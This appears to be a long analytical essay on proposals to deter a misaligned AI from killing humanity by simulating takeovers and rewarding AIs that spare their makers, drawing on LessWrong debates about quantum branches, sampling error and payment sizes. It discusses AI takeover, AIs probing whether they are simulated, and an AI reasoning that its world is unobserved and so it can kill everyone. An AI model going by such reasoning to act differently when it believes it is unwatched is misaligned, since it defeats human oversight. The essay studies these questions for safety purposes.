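A computer rerun of history probably takes the fewest resources. Based on Bostrom's estimate of what a planet-sized computer could do, the computing should take few resources compared with a prize of ten planets. Matolcsi also expects the prize to take most of the resources. The simulators could start from a period that their own records cover well, vary the chance events, and let the simulated engineers build AI in their own way. The AI's goals would come from its training, so nobody would have to choose them.

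Some reruns would end without a takeover. If a capable AI chose not to scheme and let its makers train its values away, Matolcsi would save its original code, revive it outside the simulation and reward it. The reward would be at least as large as the one for an AI that seized power and then handed that power to a successor loyal to humanity. Otherwise, an AI might seize power just to qualify for the reward.

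How close a rerun brings *Q* to *P* depends on the starting point and on what the program leaves out. A rerun might produce AI goals with about the right frequency while its fossils and starlight still showed signs of shortcuts. The simulated people might be a shortcut too. Matolcsi would prefer unconscious stand-ins, or willing actors from outside the simulation, so that nobody has to suffer. If the AI would notice the difference, he would use conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough that even the unluckiest ended up grateful for having lived. He concedes that not everyone believes every harm can be compensated.

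Watched planets take far more time and space. Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce anything that could build an AI, and nobody knows how often life gets that far. If it did so on one planet in a thousand, each takeover would require a thousand planets for billions of years, a hundred times as many as are in the prize. Most of those planets could be used for other things afterwards, though, while the prize would be lost permanently.

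In return, *Q* closely matches *P* in everything the planet records. Its rocks and genomes have real histories, and the simulators don't have to estimate the probability of each course of evolution, because physics gives each one the right share of measure. They could save time by stocking the planet with animals or people, but they might then guess wrong about what to put there. The stars would still be fake, partly to hide what the simulators were doing with the real ones. Matolcsi also sees the planets as a fallback in case simulated minds have less measure than physical ones. He finds it hard to imagine why a physical planet under a false sky would have less measure than the Earth.

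Soares suggested the third method when he made his concession. The simulators spread through space without showing themselves, find a civilization that is about to launch a misaligned AI, and wait. They stop the AI if it destroys its makers, so that it gets nothing, and give it a star if it leaves its makers a place to live. This AI really is in base reality, so the only deception it could detect is that the simulators are hiding. Soares therefore thought such a sample would have nearly the same entropy as the distribution that physics produces.

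Finding enough aliens would be difficult. There may be none within reach, and Soares allowed that a spacefaring civilization might not be able to hide without using a lot of resources. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise somebody would already have conquered the Earth. A successful AI takeover is usually the start of such an expansion, so the simulators might have to wait a long time for each takeover. They also couldn't increase *K* whenever the odds required it.

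### Buying the aliens from their AI

Soares argued that simulators who used real aliens would gain nothing by hiding. In his "sale to local aliens" they give up two stars, as they would in a secret test, and in both cases the AI gains one star on net and its makers have one star. The simulators don't have to arrive before the takeover. They could ask every misaligned AI they met whether it had kept a copy of its makers, and an AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to keep one.

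But a stored copy is much less than Matolcsi wants. Storing the brain states of a whole species takes very few resources compared with what a star provides, so even a slight chance of a buyer would make it worthwhile. The AI could still kill everyone and take the planet apart, and Soares thinks "the AI kills us all" is a fair description of that outcome. Matolcsi would give the AI two planets if it uploaded people and let them live on in a virtual world, provided his advisers assured him that their experiences were like those of physical people. He would give the full ten only if it left humans physically alive.

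Soares also observed that when humans say they would rescue aliens from an AI and teach them the meaning of friendship, they don't usually add "if the aliens would have done the same for us". The impulse seems to come from kindness rather than an agreement. Aliens with other impulses might buy humans for their own purposes.

Matolcsi still wanted to run invented simulations alongside the purchases. An AI that has searched everything within reach and found no friendly aliens can conclude that no buyer is coming. If it also expects civilizations to simulate takeovers, the absence of aliens is weaker evidence, because the simulators might have left them out. Matolcsi thought the invented simulations would add some safety in worlds without friendly aliens, though he added that the disagreement was perhaps not very important.

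### Departing from the true proportions

An AI might conclude that its makers were too disorganized to have built a safe AI, and so that none of their descendants are running simulations. To prevent this, Matolcsi would include simulated civilizations that are less coordinated and less prepared than his own. An AI with disorganized makers then has to consider that a more competent version of humanity may have simulated them.

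Much of this adjustment brings *Q* closer to *P*. Competent civilizations win more often, so simulators who only copied civilizations like their own would miss most of the ones that lose. Suppose half of 1,000 worlds of equal measure have well-coordinated civilizations and half have poorly coordinated ones. The well-coordinated civilizations win in 250 of their 500 worlds, and the poorly coordinated ones never win. That leaves 250 real misaligned AIs with well-coordinated makers and 500 with poorly coordinated ones. Each of the 250 winning worlds runs three simulations, for a total of 750.

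| Share of simulations with poorly coordinated makers | Probability of being simulated, poorly coordinated makers | Probability of being simulated, well-coordinated makers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 percent | 75 percent |
| Half | 43 percent | 60 percent |
| Two-thirds (the true share) | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Nine-tenths | 57 percent | 23 percent |
| All | 60 percent | 0 percent |

Simulators who copy only their own kind leave 500 of the 750 lost worlds unprotected. If they devote two-thirds of their simulations to poorly coordinated civilizations, *Q* matches *P*. A larger share gains nothing here, because an AI offered ten planets for one needs only about a 9 percent chance of being in a simulation to accept. Simulating only poorly coordinated civilizations would leave unprotected the 250 well-coordinated worlds that lost.

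Greenblatt thought this mattered only for AIs with a poor decision theory, such as causal decision theory. Matolcsi replied that it amounted to an insurance contract, in which civilizations that don't yet know how competent they are decide to rescue less competent ones if they win, hoping that more competent ones have decided to do the same for them. Greenblatt agreed that the contract made sense, as long as the argument didn't depend on creating extra simulated observers.

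Matolcsi's other proposal is to simulate an Earth in a universe with vastly less to conquer. An AI there might suspect that the world outside was much bigger than its own, and would give up a good deal for a tiny fraction of it. This departs much further from *P*. If no such small universe exists in base reality, the AI rewarded in every one of these simulations was never a danger. An AI in a universe like ours would also see that its universe wasn't one of the small ones, so it would have to reason that somebody in a still larger universe might regard ours as small.

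Matolcsi found this confusing if there is no largest size of universe. If there is one, civilizations that didn't yet know the range of sizes could all agree to help those in smaller universes. Once the inhabitants of the largest learned that no one in a larger universe would help them in return, charity would be their only motive. Greenblatt doubted that the scheme would get humanity rescued in this way. He expected that rescuers would have to use more resources to save worlds with more measure.

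Matolcsi also considered altering a simulated AI's calculations so that it always concluded its makers had almost no chance of success. A real AI that reached the same conclusion could then no longer trust it. He had doubts about tampering with minds, though, and thought his other ideas might make this unnecessary.

### AIs the simulators refuse to create

Matolcsi rejects a rule that simulators must not create AIs that can feel, because a real AI that could feel would then know that nobody was simulating it. He relies instead on the principle that every being the simulators create should end up glad to exist, but this also excludes some AIs.

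He imagines an AI that is constantly miserable because so much of the universe isn't made of paperclips. It regrets coming into existence but doesn't want anyone to shut it down, because it still wants to make paperclips. Ten planets would hardly make it less miserable. It could reason that decent simulators would never have created it, so its world must be real and it can kill everyone. This AI would learn from Matolcsi's own post that the offer doesn't apply to it.

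If a type of AI really arises but the simulators never draw it, *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) is infinite and no reward is large enough. D is then also infinite, even if the type accounts for only one takeover in a trillion, but the actual loss is only that type's share of the lost worlds. Matolcsi accepts this loss because he cares more about the principle than about this case, and he thinks such an AI is unlikely to arise. He also finds it plausible that a miserable AI would treat the creation of simulated miserable AIs as a threat and refuse to give in.

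A contented AI could try to exploit the principle by creating a being that could never be glad of its existence. If nobody stepped in, the AI would know that its world was real. But this counts as testing the simulation before making the commitment, so simulators would stop the AI before it finished and might withhold even the server they usually give to AIs that fail. An AI that thinks it is probably simulated therefore has good reason not to try. The miserable AI doesn't take this risk because it already has its evidence without running a test.

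One possible remedy comes from a dispute about consciousness in the comments. Matolcsi had written that he knew he was conscious and not a "p-zombie", a hypothetical being that is physically identical to a person but feels nothing. The commenter Stephen Fowler denied that Matolcsi could know this, and compared him to a program that can check the colour of its server rack only by calling a function that always returns "blue". If similar programs on red racks also get "blue", the result doesn't establish what colour the program's own rack is.

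If Fowler is right that unfeeling duplicates are possible, simulators could run an AI that didn't suffer but reasoned exactly like a miserable one. A real miserable AI could then no longer treat its misery as proof that it was real. Another commenter, green_leaf, replied that such duplicates, known as p-zombies, are impossible, and that if they were possible, conscious beings would know that they weren't zombies. If the first claim is right, simulators can't build the duplicate, and if the second is right, the duplicate wouldn't help them because a miserable AI would know that it wasn't one.

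They could also predict what the miserable AI would choose without running it, which Greenblatt recommended as a way to avoid the ethical problems of simulating sentient AIs. But this would only influence an AI willing to act on an updateless policy, and Matolcsi was unsure whether anyone could accurately predict such a complex mind without creating one that has experiences.

### Goals that planets can't satisfy

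Planets are useful to AIs with many different goals, whether they want obelisks or, in an example of Matolcsi's, rats on heroin. The simulators therefore need to look closely at what an AI wants only if it has no use for distant planets or would use them in ways the simulators can't tolerate. By then they have the AI and can negotiate with it.

Matolcsi thinks an intolerable goal is more likely than a miserable AI. An AI trained on human data might care strongly about what happens to humans or other sentient beings, and want something so cruel that giving it ten planets would be an atrocity. Or its goal might concern the humans in its own world, and the simulators couldn't fulfill that goal without taking away those people's freedom. If the simulators used actors or unconscious stand-ins instead, the AI might lose interest once it found out.

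The simulators would create such AIs but can't give them the usual reward. Matolcsi would promise that if the AI first bound itself to leave the humans alone, the simulators would try in good faith to find a deal it considered as good as pursuing its goal on ten planets. An AI that loves hunting foxes might get thirty planets instead of ten, provided it hunted only robot foxes that couldn't feel. Thirty is enough if a planet of robot foxes is worth at least a third as much to the AI as a planet of real ones. If the substitute is worth a fraction *s* of the real thing, the simulators have to offer 10/*s* planets to match the original prize. That is 10,000 planets at *s* = 0.001, and no number is enough at *s* = 0.

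Some of these AIs might justify a larger bargain. Even people who care little about saving one Earth might be horrified by what such an AI would do with a whole universe. Matolcsi would therefore offer "quite a lot" to an AI that also gave up the parts of its plans humans found most objectionable.

However, an AI in base reality cannot negotiate. It would spare people only if it predicted that simulators would have found a substitute it liked. This is harder to predict when its goal is stranger, and Matolcsi accepts that with some AIs no meaningful compromise may exist. Such an AI might conclude that it probably wouldn't get what it wanted even in a simulation, and so destroy the Earth.

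An AI might also want the Earth in particular. A commenter called TsviBT suspected that the Earth was a "Thneed", Dr. Seuss's word for a thing that everyone needs. If both sides value a Thneed equally, trading it gains nothing and uses up resources. TsviBT therefore thought that a humanity with ten percent of the future could save at most ten percent of the lost Earths. Matolcsi answered that he values the Earth far more than most AIs would, so he can offer ten distant planets for it and leave both sides better off. TsviBT agreed that humanity could then save many more than ten percent.

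This answer depends on the AI seeing the Earth as one planet among many. If it cares deeply about doing something with this particular planet, distant ones may be no use to it. Matolcsi called that case "rough" and thought compromise might fail there, but expected it to be fairly rare. The simulators could perhaps offer a replica of the Earth without people on it, but that would not satisfy an AI that cared about the original.

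### AIs that ignore the argument

All of these AIs at least consider that they may be in a simulation. An AI that dismisses the idea takes the Earth no matter how well the simulators sample or how much they offer. Matolcsi lists this as a way his plan could fail. He guesses that an AI with so little imagination couldn't carry out the complicated plot needed to take over the world, but admits that some people are very shrewd in politics and would never take a simulation argument seriously. The commenter Yair Halberstadt pictured an AI turning everyone into paperclips while somebody ran after it protesting about simulations. Matolcsi was sympathetic, and thought the other participants were too quick to assume that the AI would behave optimally.

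A commenter called Ape in the coat expected most AIs to be of this kind, and argued that humans wrongly assume an AI will find anthropic reasoning as confusing as they do. Another commenter, Lao Mein, made nearly the opposite guess from Matolcsi about which AIs could take over. Lao Mein argued that an AI that accepts such arguments would also fall for "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises a reward so enormous that it seems to outweigh the tiny chance that he is telling the truth. Others would learn to exploit this weakness, and the AI would never take over a world.

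But an AI can refuse such strangers and still accept Matolcsi's offer. Giving up one planet for a two-in-three chance of ten is an ordinary good bet. It would look more like a mugging if the simulators ran a single simulation with a prize of ten million planets. This is one reason Matolcsi prefers a million simulations with a prize of ten planets in each, which require the same number of planets but give an AI that counts simulations a much higher probability of being in one.

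*Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), a LessWrong post that links to Matolcsi's, later raised the question for AIs that care mainly about reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a broader class of AIs, which want to have influence after deployment or want something that leads almost directly to it. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, these AIs often take very little to satisfy and might respond to remote incentives from people who never gained access to the project that built them. If so, simulators might win them over for much less than ten planets. But the same article treats this as a danger, because other misaligned AIs, or humans trying to take power, could make them offers too.

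## Which quantum branches can pay for which lost worlds

Even an AI that would accept a small reward can get one only from branches where humanity survived its own AI. Nate Soares doubts that humanity in those branches has enough to offer. In a comment on his 2022 post about decision theory, he imagined that humanity was "75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory". Each coincidence halves the share of branches where humanity succeeds, so 75 of them leave 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one branch in 4 × 10²².

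Matolcsi first read this figure as an estimate of humanity's chances, and replied that he didn't believe they were so low. Soares explained in the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the figure is the point at which survivors can no longer buy a star. By the earlier estimate, the universe has enough matter for 2.8 × 10²⁸ Earths, or about 8 × 10²² Suns, which is a little over 2⁷⁶. If the survivors hold 2⁻⁷⁵ of the measure and give away everything they own, each lost world gets about two stars. If their share is much smaller, each lost world gets less than one star.

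The survivors only need the AI to give up one planet, rather than a whole star. If they spent all their matter, they could offer the AI more than one Earth's worth for each lost world until their share fell to about 2⁻⁹⁴. But nobody proposes to spend everything. Spending a millionth of their matter would lower the limit by 20 bits, to about 75 bits.

| Bits lost | Earths per lost world if survivors spend everything | If they spend a millionth |
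|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 60 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 24,000 |
| 75 | 740,000 (about two stars) | 0.7 |
| 80 | 23,000 | 0.02 |
| 94 | 1.4 | about a millionth |

### Recent splits and old ones

The number of bits the survivors lose depends on which survivors pay. Soares describes a trade-off based on how long ago their branch split from the lost one.

The branches at one extreme split off at the last moment. Their people are almost exactly the people who died, remember the same lives, and have a strong motive to help. They also know a great deal about the AI, because the same engineers were building it in the same laboratory. But if failure was nearly certain by then, almost none of these branches survive. Soares remarks that by the time a branch has exactly the right AI code to simulate, it is usually too late, and its people are dead too. He pictures people who have already heard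 "the thunder of the self-replicating factories" and hope that other versions of themselves will save them, but nearly all of those versions are in the same position.

People can be strict about who counts as another version of themselves. Soares once watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat and lose. The friend mourned that a different person would get to eat it, although he and that person had split only a moment before.

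Branches at the other extreme split from ours so long ago that they share nothing with us except, perhaps, the origin of life. More of them may survive, but Soares argues that their inhabitants have an enormous number of lost worlds to save, have trouble telling lost worlds from worlds that never existed, and probably care more about lost worlds closer to their own.

A larger number of lost worlds isn't a problem in itself, because only the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters, as Matolcsi said. Including branches that split off earlier adds saved worlds as well as lost ones, and each saved world can use a quantum random number to choose which lost world to help. But more distant saved worlds may care less about the lost ones and may sample them badly.

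Some splits fall between the extremes, a few years or decades before the end. Soares didn't know when a doomed civilization passes its last point of no return. He thought it might be weeks, months or years before the end, but not decades, because over decades chance can replace much of the population. He asked how many bits it would have taken in the 1880s to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science, and said he had no idea.

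Matolcsi saw no reason to count only branches that split from the present, and would include those that split off 200 years ago. The survivors only have to be similar enough to us that his writing the proposal is evidence that one of them would write it too. Uncertainty about how AI will turn out is probably common among civilizations building it, including those that succeed, so he expected many of them to think of hedging this way.

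The date of the split also affects whether our intentions matter. Matolcsi argued that if we decide to pay when we win, this is evidence that luckier people decide the same, so in a sense our decision helps to save us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman from a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child deserves almost none of the credit for the rescue. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a civilization that split off long ago, but not for one that contains genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions should be fairly strongly correlated with ours.

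### One survivor in a billion

Soares's main example of a distant rescuer is dath ilan, a fictional Earth with a far more competent civilization, invented by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dath ilan is the one-in-a-billion survivor in the earlier calculation. It tosses 30 quantum coins to choose which lost world to help, then uses a millionth of its own resources to help it. The scarcity of survivors accounts for 30 bits and the small share of resources for 20, and each lost world still gets far more than it needs.

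Adding Soares's 50 bits of sampling error to the 30 bits of scarcity gives 80 bits, which exceeds the 75-bit limit for buying a star. A whole universe would still be enough to buy planets, but dath ilan's budget of a millionth of its universe comes to about a fiftieth of the Earth for each lost world, and any AI that knew this would refuse the trade.

If the AI can't notice the sampling error, however, only the 30 bits count, and dath ilan can save every lost Earth very cheaply.

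### How much chance can change

If branches that split recently contained a reasonable number of survivors, dath ilan would not be needed to pay for the lost worlds. Soares wrote in 2022 that the outcome was probably "grossly overdetermined" from the current position. Matolcsi found it very surprising that the chance of a different outcome over five years could be as low as 2⁻⁷⁵. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip production, while the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalize experiments that worked. Many such events would affect whether humanity succeeds, and 2⁻⁷⁵ is a very low total probability for them.

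Quantum events can have large-scale effects. Thomas Kwa (2024) argued in *Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election* that quantum chance leaves more than 0.1 percent uncertainty about an American presidential election four years ahead. Radioactive decays shift particles by a few nanometres, and disturbances in the weather double about every four days. At that rate a disturbance grows by a factor of 10¹⁵ in 200 days, roughly from a nanometre to a thousand kilometres. Nearly all children conceived after the disturbance spreads would have different genes.

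A commenter, faul_sname, estimated that two inches of rain on the western tip of Florida would have reversed the 2000 election, which was decided by 537 votes. Oliver Habryka, who had prompted Kwa's question, expected large-scale patterns to survive such disturbances, so that an observer who knew all of those patterns could predict the result with more than 99.9 percent confidence. Steven Byrnes agreed with Kwa, reasoning that a 10 percent chance that an election is close enough to depend on accidents, multiplied by a 1 percent chance that different quantum outcomes would then change the winner, already gives 0.1 percent. His own guess was between 1 and 10 percent.

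An event with a 0.1 percent chance uses up about ten bits, so 75 bits allow seven such events in a row, chosen for their effect on AI. Seven reversed elections might well save a civilization that was close to succeeding, but they might do nothing for one that has to discover a field of science it has barely begun. Soares suggested, as a very rough rule, that the number of bits needed is about the number it would take to specify a safe AI to people who know what that civilization knows, and elections don't supply this information directly.

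Matolcsi had another argument, based on Soares's own career. Soares works on AI safety, so he presumably thinks a year of his work makes an appreciable difference. Because illnesses and other accidents vary between branches, Matolcsi estimated that the luckiest tenth of branches get about a hundredth of a year more of Soares's work over a year than the middle ones. If humanity survives in only 2⁻⁷⁵ of all branches, then even if all of those are in the luckiest tenth, they make up only about 2⁻⁷² of it. The extra work can therefore improve humanity's chances by at most about 2⁻⁷², and a full year of work by a hundred times as much, or about 2⁻⁶⁵. (Matolcsi gave the looser limit of 2⁻⁶².) He allowed that even this might be worth doing with the whole future at stake, but he thought Soares should work on malaria instead if humanity survived in only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of branches.

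Ryan Greenblatt illustrated the argument with Soares's birth. Suppose that without Soares, the chance of a takeover would be higher by one in ten billion. Whether he was conceived depended on a little quantum randomness about 35 years ago (Greenblatt was guessing his age). If that was a single even-odds event, at least one in 20 billion of the branches from that time survive, or about 2⁻³⁴. For a split ten years ago, Greenblatt allowed ten bits of luck to give Soares one extra week of work, which would lower the chance of a takeover by about one in ten trillion. At least 10⁻¹⁶ of the branches from that time would then survive, or about 2⁻⁵³.

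Both are far above 2⁻⁷⁵. With the older split, some of the people paying would also have a personal stake, because many people now over 50 were already alive then and would care about other versions of themselves and their children. Greenblatt guessed that they would care at least a tenth as much as people who had not diverged at all. That adds about three bits, for a total of 37. This leaves 38 bits for sampling errors before the survivors can no longer buy a star.

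This is enough to trade for planets, but perhaps not for the Earth's safety. Greenblatt admitted that one surviving branch in ten billion would be "rough from a trade perspective". Matolcsi agreed, because keeping humans physically alive could delay the AI's expansion, and he estimated that a year's delay might make it lose a hundred-millionth of its universe. Survivors with a ten-billionth of the measure couldn't make up for that loss even if they gave the AI everything they had.

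### Not knowing and being outnumbered

Soares answered that his opponents were confusing uncertainty about whether humanity will survive with the share of quantum branches in which it does. A person who gives humanity a 20 percent chance need not believe that it survives in 20 percent of branches. The person may instead be unsure whether the problem is easy enough that nearly all civilizations like ours survive or so hard that practically none do. Ben Pace, another participant, drew the same distinction.

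Hilary Greaves (2003) argues in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that someone who accepts many worlds has no uncertainty about which outcome of a quantum event will happen, because all of them will. She interprets a branch's weight as how much a rational agent cares about it. On this view, a measure of 2⁻⁷⁵ doesn't represent anyone's uncertainty, whereas people are uncertain how hard it is to make AI safe.

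This is a good reply to the argument from Soares's career, because his work is worth doing if there is a fair chance that it can affect the outcome, even if it would be wasted in a hopeless world. Greenblatt had conceded that his calculation averaged over such possibilities, although the trade depends on what happens in each. But when Matolcsi pressed him, Soares agreed that in some worlds he considers plausible, the share of branches from now on in which the Earth survives is well above 2⁻⁷⁵. He maintained only that if the Earth is doomed, saving it would probably take more than 75 bits of luck from today. He held this view tentatively, and thought 75 bits would very likely have been enough 50 years ago.

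The AI's decision depends on whether it can tell which kind of world it is in. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, one in which half of all branches survive and one in which only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of them do. Suppose also that each surviving branch runs a single simulation.

| What the AI knows | Odds of being simulated | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of branches survive | 1 to 1 | more than 1 planet |
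| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of branches survive | 1 to 10³⁰ | more than 10³⁰ planets |
| Only that both were equally likely | 1 to 3 | more than 3 planets |

If an AI in the hopeless world can't yet tell that the world is hopeless, it will accept ten planets, even though almost nobody can provide them. A commenter called gb argued along these lines that the AI can't know from the outset that humans would never have solved the problem, because it needs evidence about how intelligent they are. Passing the test would presumably mean committing before it collected that evidence. Habryka didn't see why the AI had to decide so early, since superintelligences that trade across branches can take as long as they like to work things out. That is true of the trade Soares had in mind, but Matolcsi's simulators reward only an AI that commits early. The problem for the simulators is that an AI able to take over a civilization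 may already have a good idea of how close that civilization came to success.

Greenblatt thought civilizations could use the same ignorance to insure one another. Imagine three planets, each with an independent 50 percent chance of losing to its AI, whose inhabitants would all give a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that wins will pay the AIs on the others to spare their makers. The inhabitants then die only if all three planets lose, so each planet's risk falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent.

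Soares replied that nobody wants to share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Similarly, competent civilizations can think a little longer, realize they are competent, and decline to insure the others. Greenblatt answered that the smoker should have joined at the age of ten, before he started smoking. A civilization that follows updateless decision theory would honour the agreement it would have wanted before it knew how competent it was.

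Even if every member honours the agreement, a pool fails when all its members lose together. If a single fact about computer science decides the fate of all three planets, each still faces its original risk of one in two. Greenblatt thought such complete failure unlikely. He expected more than 0.1 percent of civilizations that look about as competent as ours to survive, even in the worst tenth of cases. A survival rate of 0.1 percent is a factor of about a thousand, or only ten bits. Soares saw a decent chance that the failures were "hypercorrelated". He gave much of his probability of doom to worlds where dath ilan could handle the problem and Earth came nowhere near. In those worlds, a pool of similar aliens would help little more than a pool of human branches from the last 12,000 years.

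A 2025 proposal would deliberately weaken the correlation by having each civilization choose its strategy at random. Suppose there are two strategies, exactly one works, and nobody knows which. If every branch chooses the same one, there is an even chance that they all die and no branch is left to rescue the others. If each branch decides by tossing a quantum coin, half of them survive whichever strategy works. The expected number of survivors is the same, but some branches always survive to rescue the rest. The coin has to be quantum because a coin whose result was already settled would land the same way in every branch. Randomizing doesn't help if neither strategy works, which is the case Soares fears most.

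### Recreating the dead

Survivors might also help the dead without trading with the AI. Soares asked why distant civilizations shouldn't "cut out the middleman" and recreate some civilization that died, without spending resources on a deal with its killer. TsviBT proposed a simple version in which friendly AIs simulate many possible worlds, use quantum coins to vary them, find people who are about to die from any cause, and bring them into the survivors' world. Habryka thought it would be much easier to recreate the Earth as a reserve than to save it by trade, and wasn't sure which he would prefer.

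The rescuers still have to work out who died. In one respect this is harder than working out what to offer the AI, though Soares thought it might not be. A real AI may spare its humans because of a simulation that differs from its own world in ways it can't detect. But a recreated person has to match someone who really lived in every detail that makes them the same person, and there may be far more of those details than a young AI could check. Otherwise the rescuers have created a new person with invented memories, and the dead remain dead. If the rescuers sampled perfectly, each lost person would reappear somewhere in the right proportion, as in Turchin's analogy, but each bit of error in their sampling would halve the share of rescues that reached anyone who had existed.

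Recreation also doesn't prevent the killing. Matolcsi wants his friends and their children to keep living on the physical Earth. Soares similarly thought it would not be very honest to tell people they won't really die because someone with their genes and childhood, whose life diverged from theirs years ago, will wake up in a simulation chamber.

He then used this as an objection to the trade. If distant rescues don't seem very real to us, distant payments may not seem very real to the AI, and it might toss quantum coins to spare humanity in only a tiny fraction of branches. An AI that values all planets equally, weighted by measure, has no reason to discount the payments in this way. But quantum coins would let survivors with few resources pay for part of a rescue. At 80 bits and a budget of a millionth, dath ilan can't pay for every lost Earth, but it could offer to pay the AI for sparing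 humanity in one or two percent of the AI's branches.

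## Setting the number of simulations and the total payment

To save every lost world, rather than one or two percent of them, the survivors have to offer more than a real AI loses by sparing humanity. Suppose that all universes are the same size and that the AI values resources linearly, as the paperclip maker does. Each winning world then has to pay out more than this share of its universe:

f = *K* · *R* = *c* · [(1 − *w*) / *w*] · 2ᴰ.

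This is the earlier condition for sparing humanity, except that the typical factor 2ᴰ replaces *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) and *c* is measured as a share of the AI's own universe. If the AI can't detect the errors in the sample, D counts as zero.

Most of the examples so far have set *c* at one planet. The real loss could be far larger, because keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down.

### The cost of a year's delay

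The quickest way to settle the universe may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would leave humans nowhere to live. An AI that spares humans may launch its probes later, and some galaxies will have moved out of reach by then.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculates how fast galaxies move out of reach. Anything we send out now, even at the speed of light, can reach only galaxies that are currently within 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. A sphere's volume varies with the cube of its radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. We therefore lose about three of 20 billion galaxies each year, and a prize of ten planets would not make up for that. The figure assumes that cosmic expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model predicts,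 but it hardly depends on how fast the probes travel.

Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters, and that it gives humanity little reason to hurry. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. The same reasoning applies to an AI. Matolcsi thinks a sensible AI would want to work through some hard problems before sending probes to distant galaxies, since it might lose control of them. If it needs that time anyway, and can build its first factories on Mars, sparing humanity may cause little extra delay.

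His own upper figure for *c* is higher than Ord's because he allows for the possibility that aliens are expanding towards us, which would take some of the AI's space every year that it waits. He thinks the nearest aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, so he puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than 10⁻⁸. This bound is rough, since the loss of volume would be about three times as large if aliens were closing in from every side at exactly that distance.

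With *c* at 10⁻⁸, the share of its universe that each winning world has to pay is as follows.

| Share of worlds that win (*w*) | D = 0 | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 percent |
| 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 percent |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 percent | 10 universes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 universes | 10,000 universes | 10 million universes |

Matolcsi thought people would readily give up one part in ten million. That is just enough if a tenth of worlds win and the AI notices no error in the sample. The margin is much smaller than when the AI only had to give up a planet. Even if half of all worlds win, the simulators would need the whole universe at about 27 detectable bits, and Soares's lower guess of 50 bits would take about 11 million universes.

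Matolcsi illustrated how small the lower payments are by imagining the universe divided equally among the 8 billion people alive today. Eighty of them could cover a payment of 10⁻⁸ by giving up their whole shares. He added that it would take somewhat more than 80, since fewer than half of worlds may win and the AI should get a margin. The formula gives 720 people if a tenth of worlds win, 80,000 if one in a thousand does, and about 740,000 if a tenth win and the AI can detect ten bits of error.

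Whether these people would pay is less certain. Matolcsi compared his promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, which he thought a rich adult would usually honour. A commenter replied that money matters less to most people as they get richer, but that future utilitarians will value each additional galaxy as much as the one before, so giving up a hundred-millionth would be a real sacrifice for them. Another commenter thought a young AI might put the chance that humanity keeps its word at one half, in which case the offer would have to double.

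### Choosing the number after winning

The simulators don't have to settle on *K* in advance. Matolcsi suggests they first estimate how likely their victory was, then run more simulations if it was unlikely. If a fraction *w* of worlds win, each winning world needs to run 2(1 − *w*)/*w* simulations to give an AI two-to-one odds of being simulated, which is 18 simulations if a tenth of worlds win.

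The commenter gb suggested asking the friendly superintelligence how lucky humanity had been to win. If victory had been likely, an AI in a world where humanity lost would already wonder why such capable makers had failed, and a simulation would be a natural explanation. Humanity would then need to run many simulations only if it had won by luck. This could reduce the number of simulations but not the rewards, because an AI that expects no reward for sparing simulated humans has no reason to spare real ones, however likely it thinks it is that it's in a simulation.

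### Whether the count matters

The formula contains only the product of *K* and *R*, so an AI that cares about the total should respond in the same way to many small prizes and to one large one. Nate Soares made this point with an extreme case in the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose humanity survives in a billionth of reality and simulates the AI a trillion times there. Simulated AIs then outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. Soares argued that this would not deter an AI that cares about the outer world, because it could make more of what it wants by taking the universe in front of it than humanity could offer with everything it owned in its billionth of reality.

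Soares had misread the offer as asking for the whole universe. When Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that it asked for only one planet, Soares withdrew the arithmetic but maintained, correctly, that the number of simulations made no difference. If the AI loses only the Earth, a billionth of reality has more than enough resources to compensate it, because a billionth of a universe contains far more than one planet. If it loses 10⁻⁸ of a universe, the thousand-to-one odds don't help, because each simulated AI would still need a prize of more than 10⁻¹¹ of a universe, and a trillion such prizes add up to more than ten universes.

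Soares also considered an AI that cares about its own experiences and counts each copy of itself separately. A trillion simulations would matter a great deal to it, but it would be better off if nobody had made them. Soares therefore classed the plan as a threat, which he said a sane AI would ignore. Greenblatt agreed that this case was messier and set it aside. He hoped for a deal with AIs that were happy to be simulated as long as they got, say, a millionth of the universe.

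Matolcsi agreed that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that maximizes expected utility. He still wanted many, in case the first AI to take over followed causal decision theory, which he thought was very common among humans. Oliver Habryka disagreed that it was common, citing how people respond to threats, and called the millions of simulations "mostly a distraction" from the trade between branches. Matolcsi answered that dividing the same payment among a million simulations takes almost no extra resources.

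The number of simulations matters for some kinds of AI. Suppose only one world exists, humanity had one chance in a thousand of winning it, and a real AI gives up one planet. The simulators have 20,000 planets to award. A causal AI counts only its own prize, and the probability it assigns to being simulated depends on whether it reasons by self-indication or by self-sampling among misaligned AIs.

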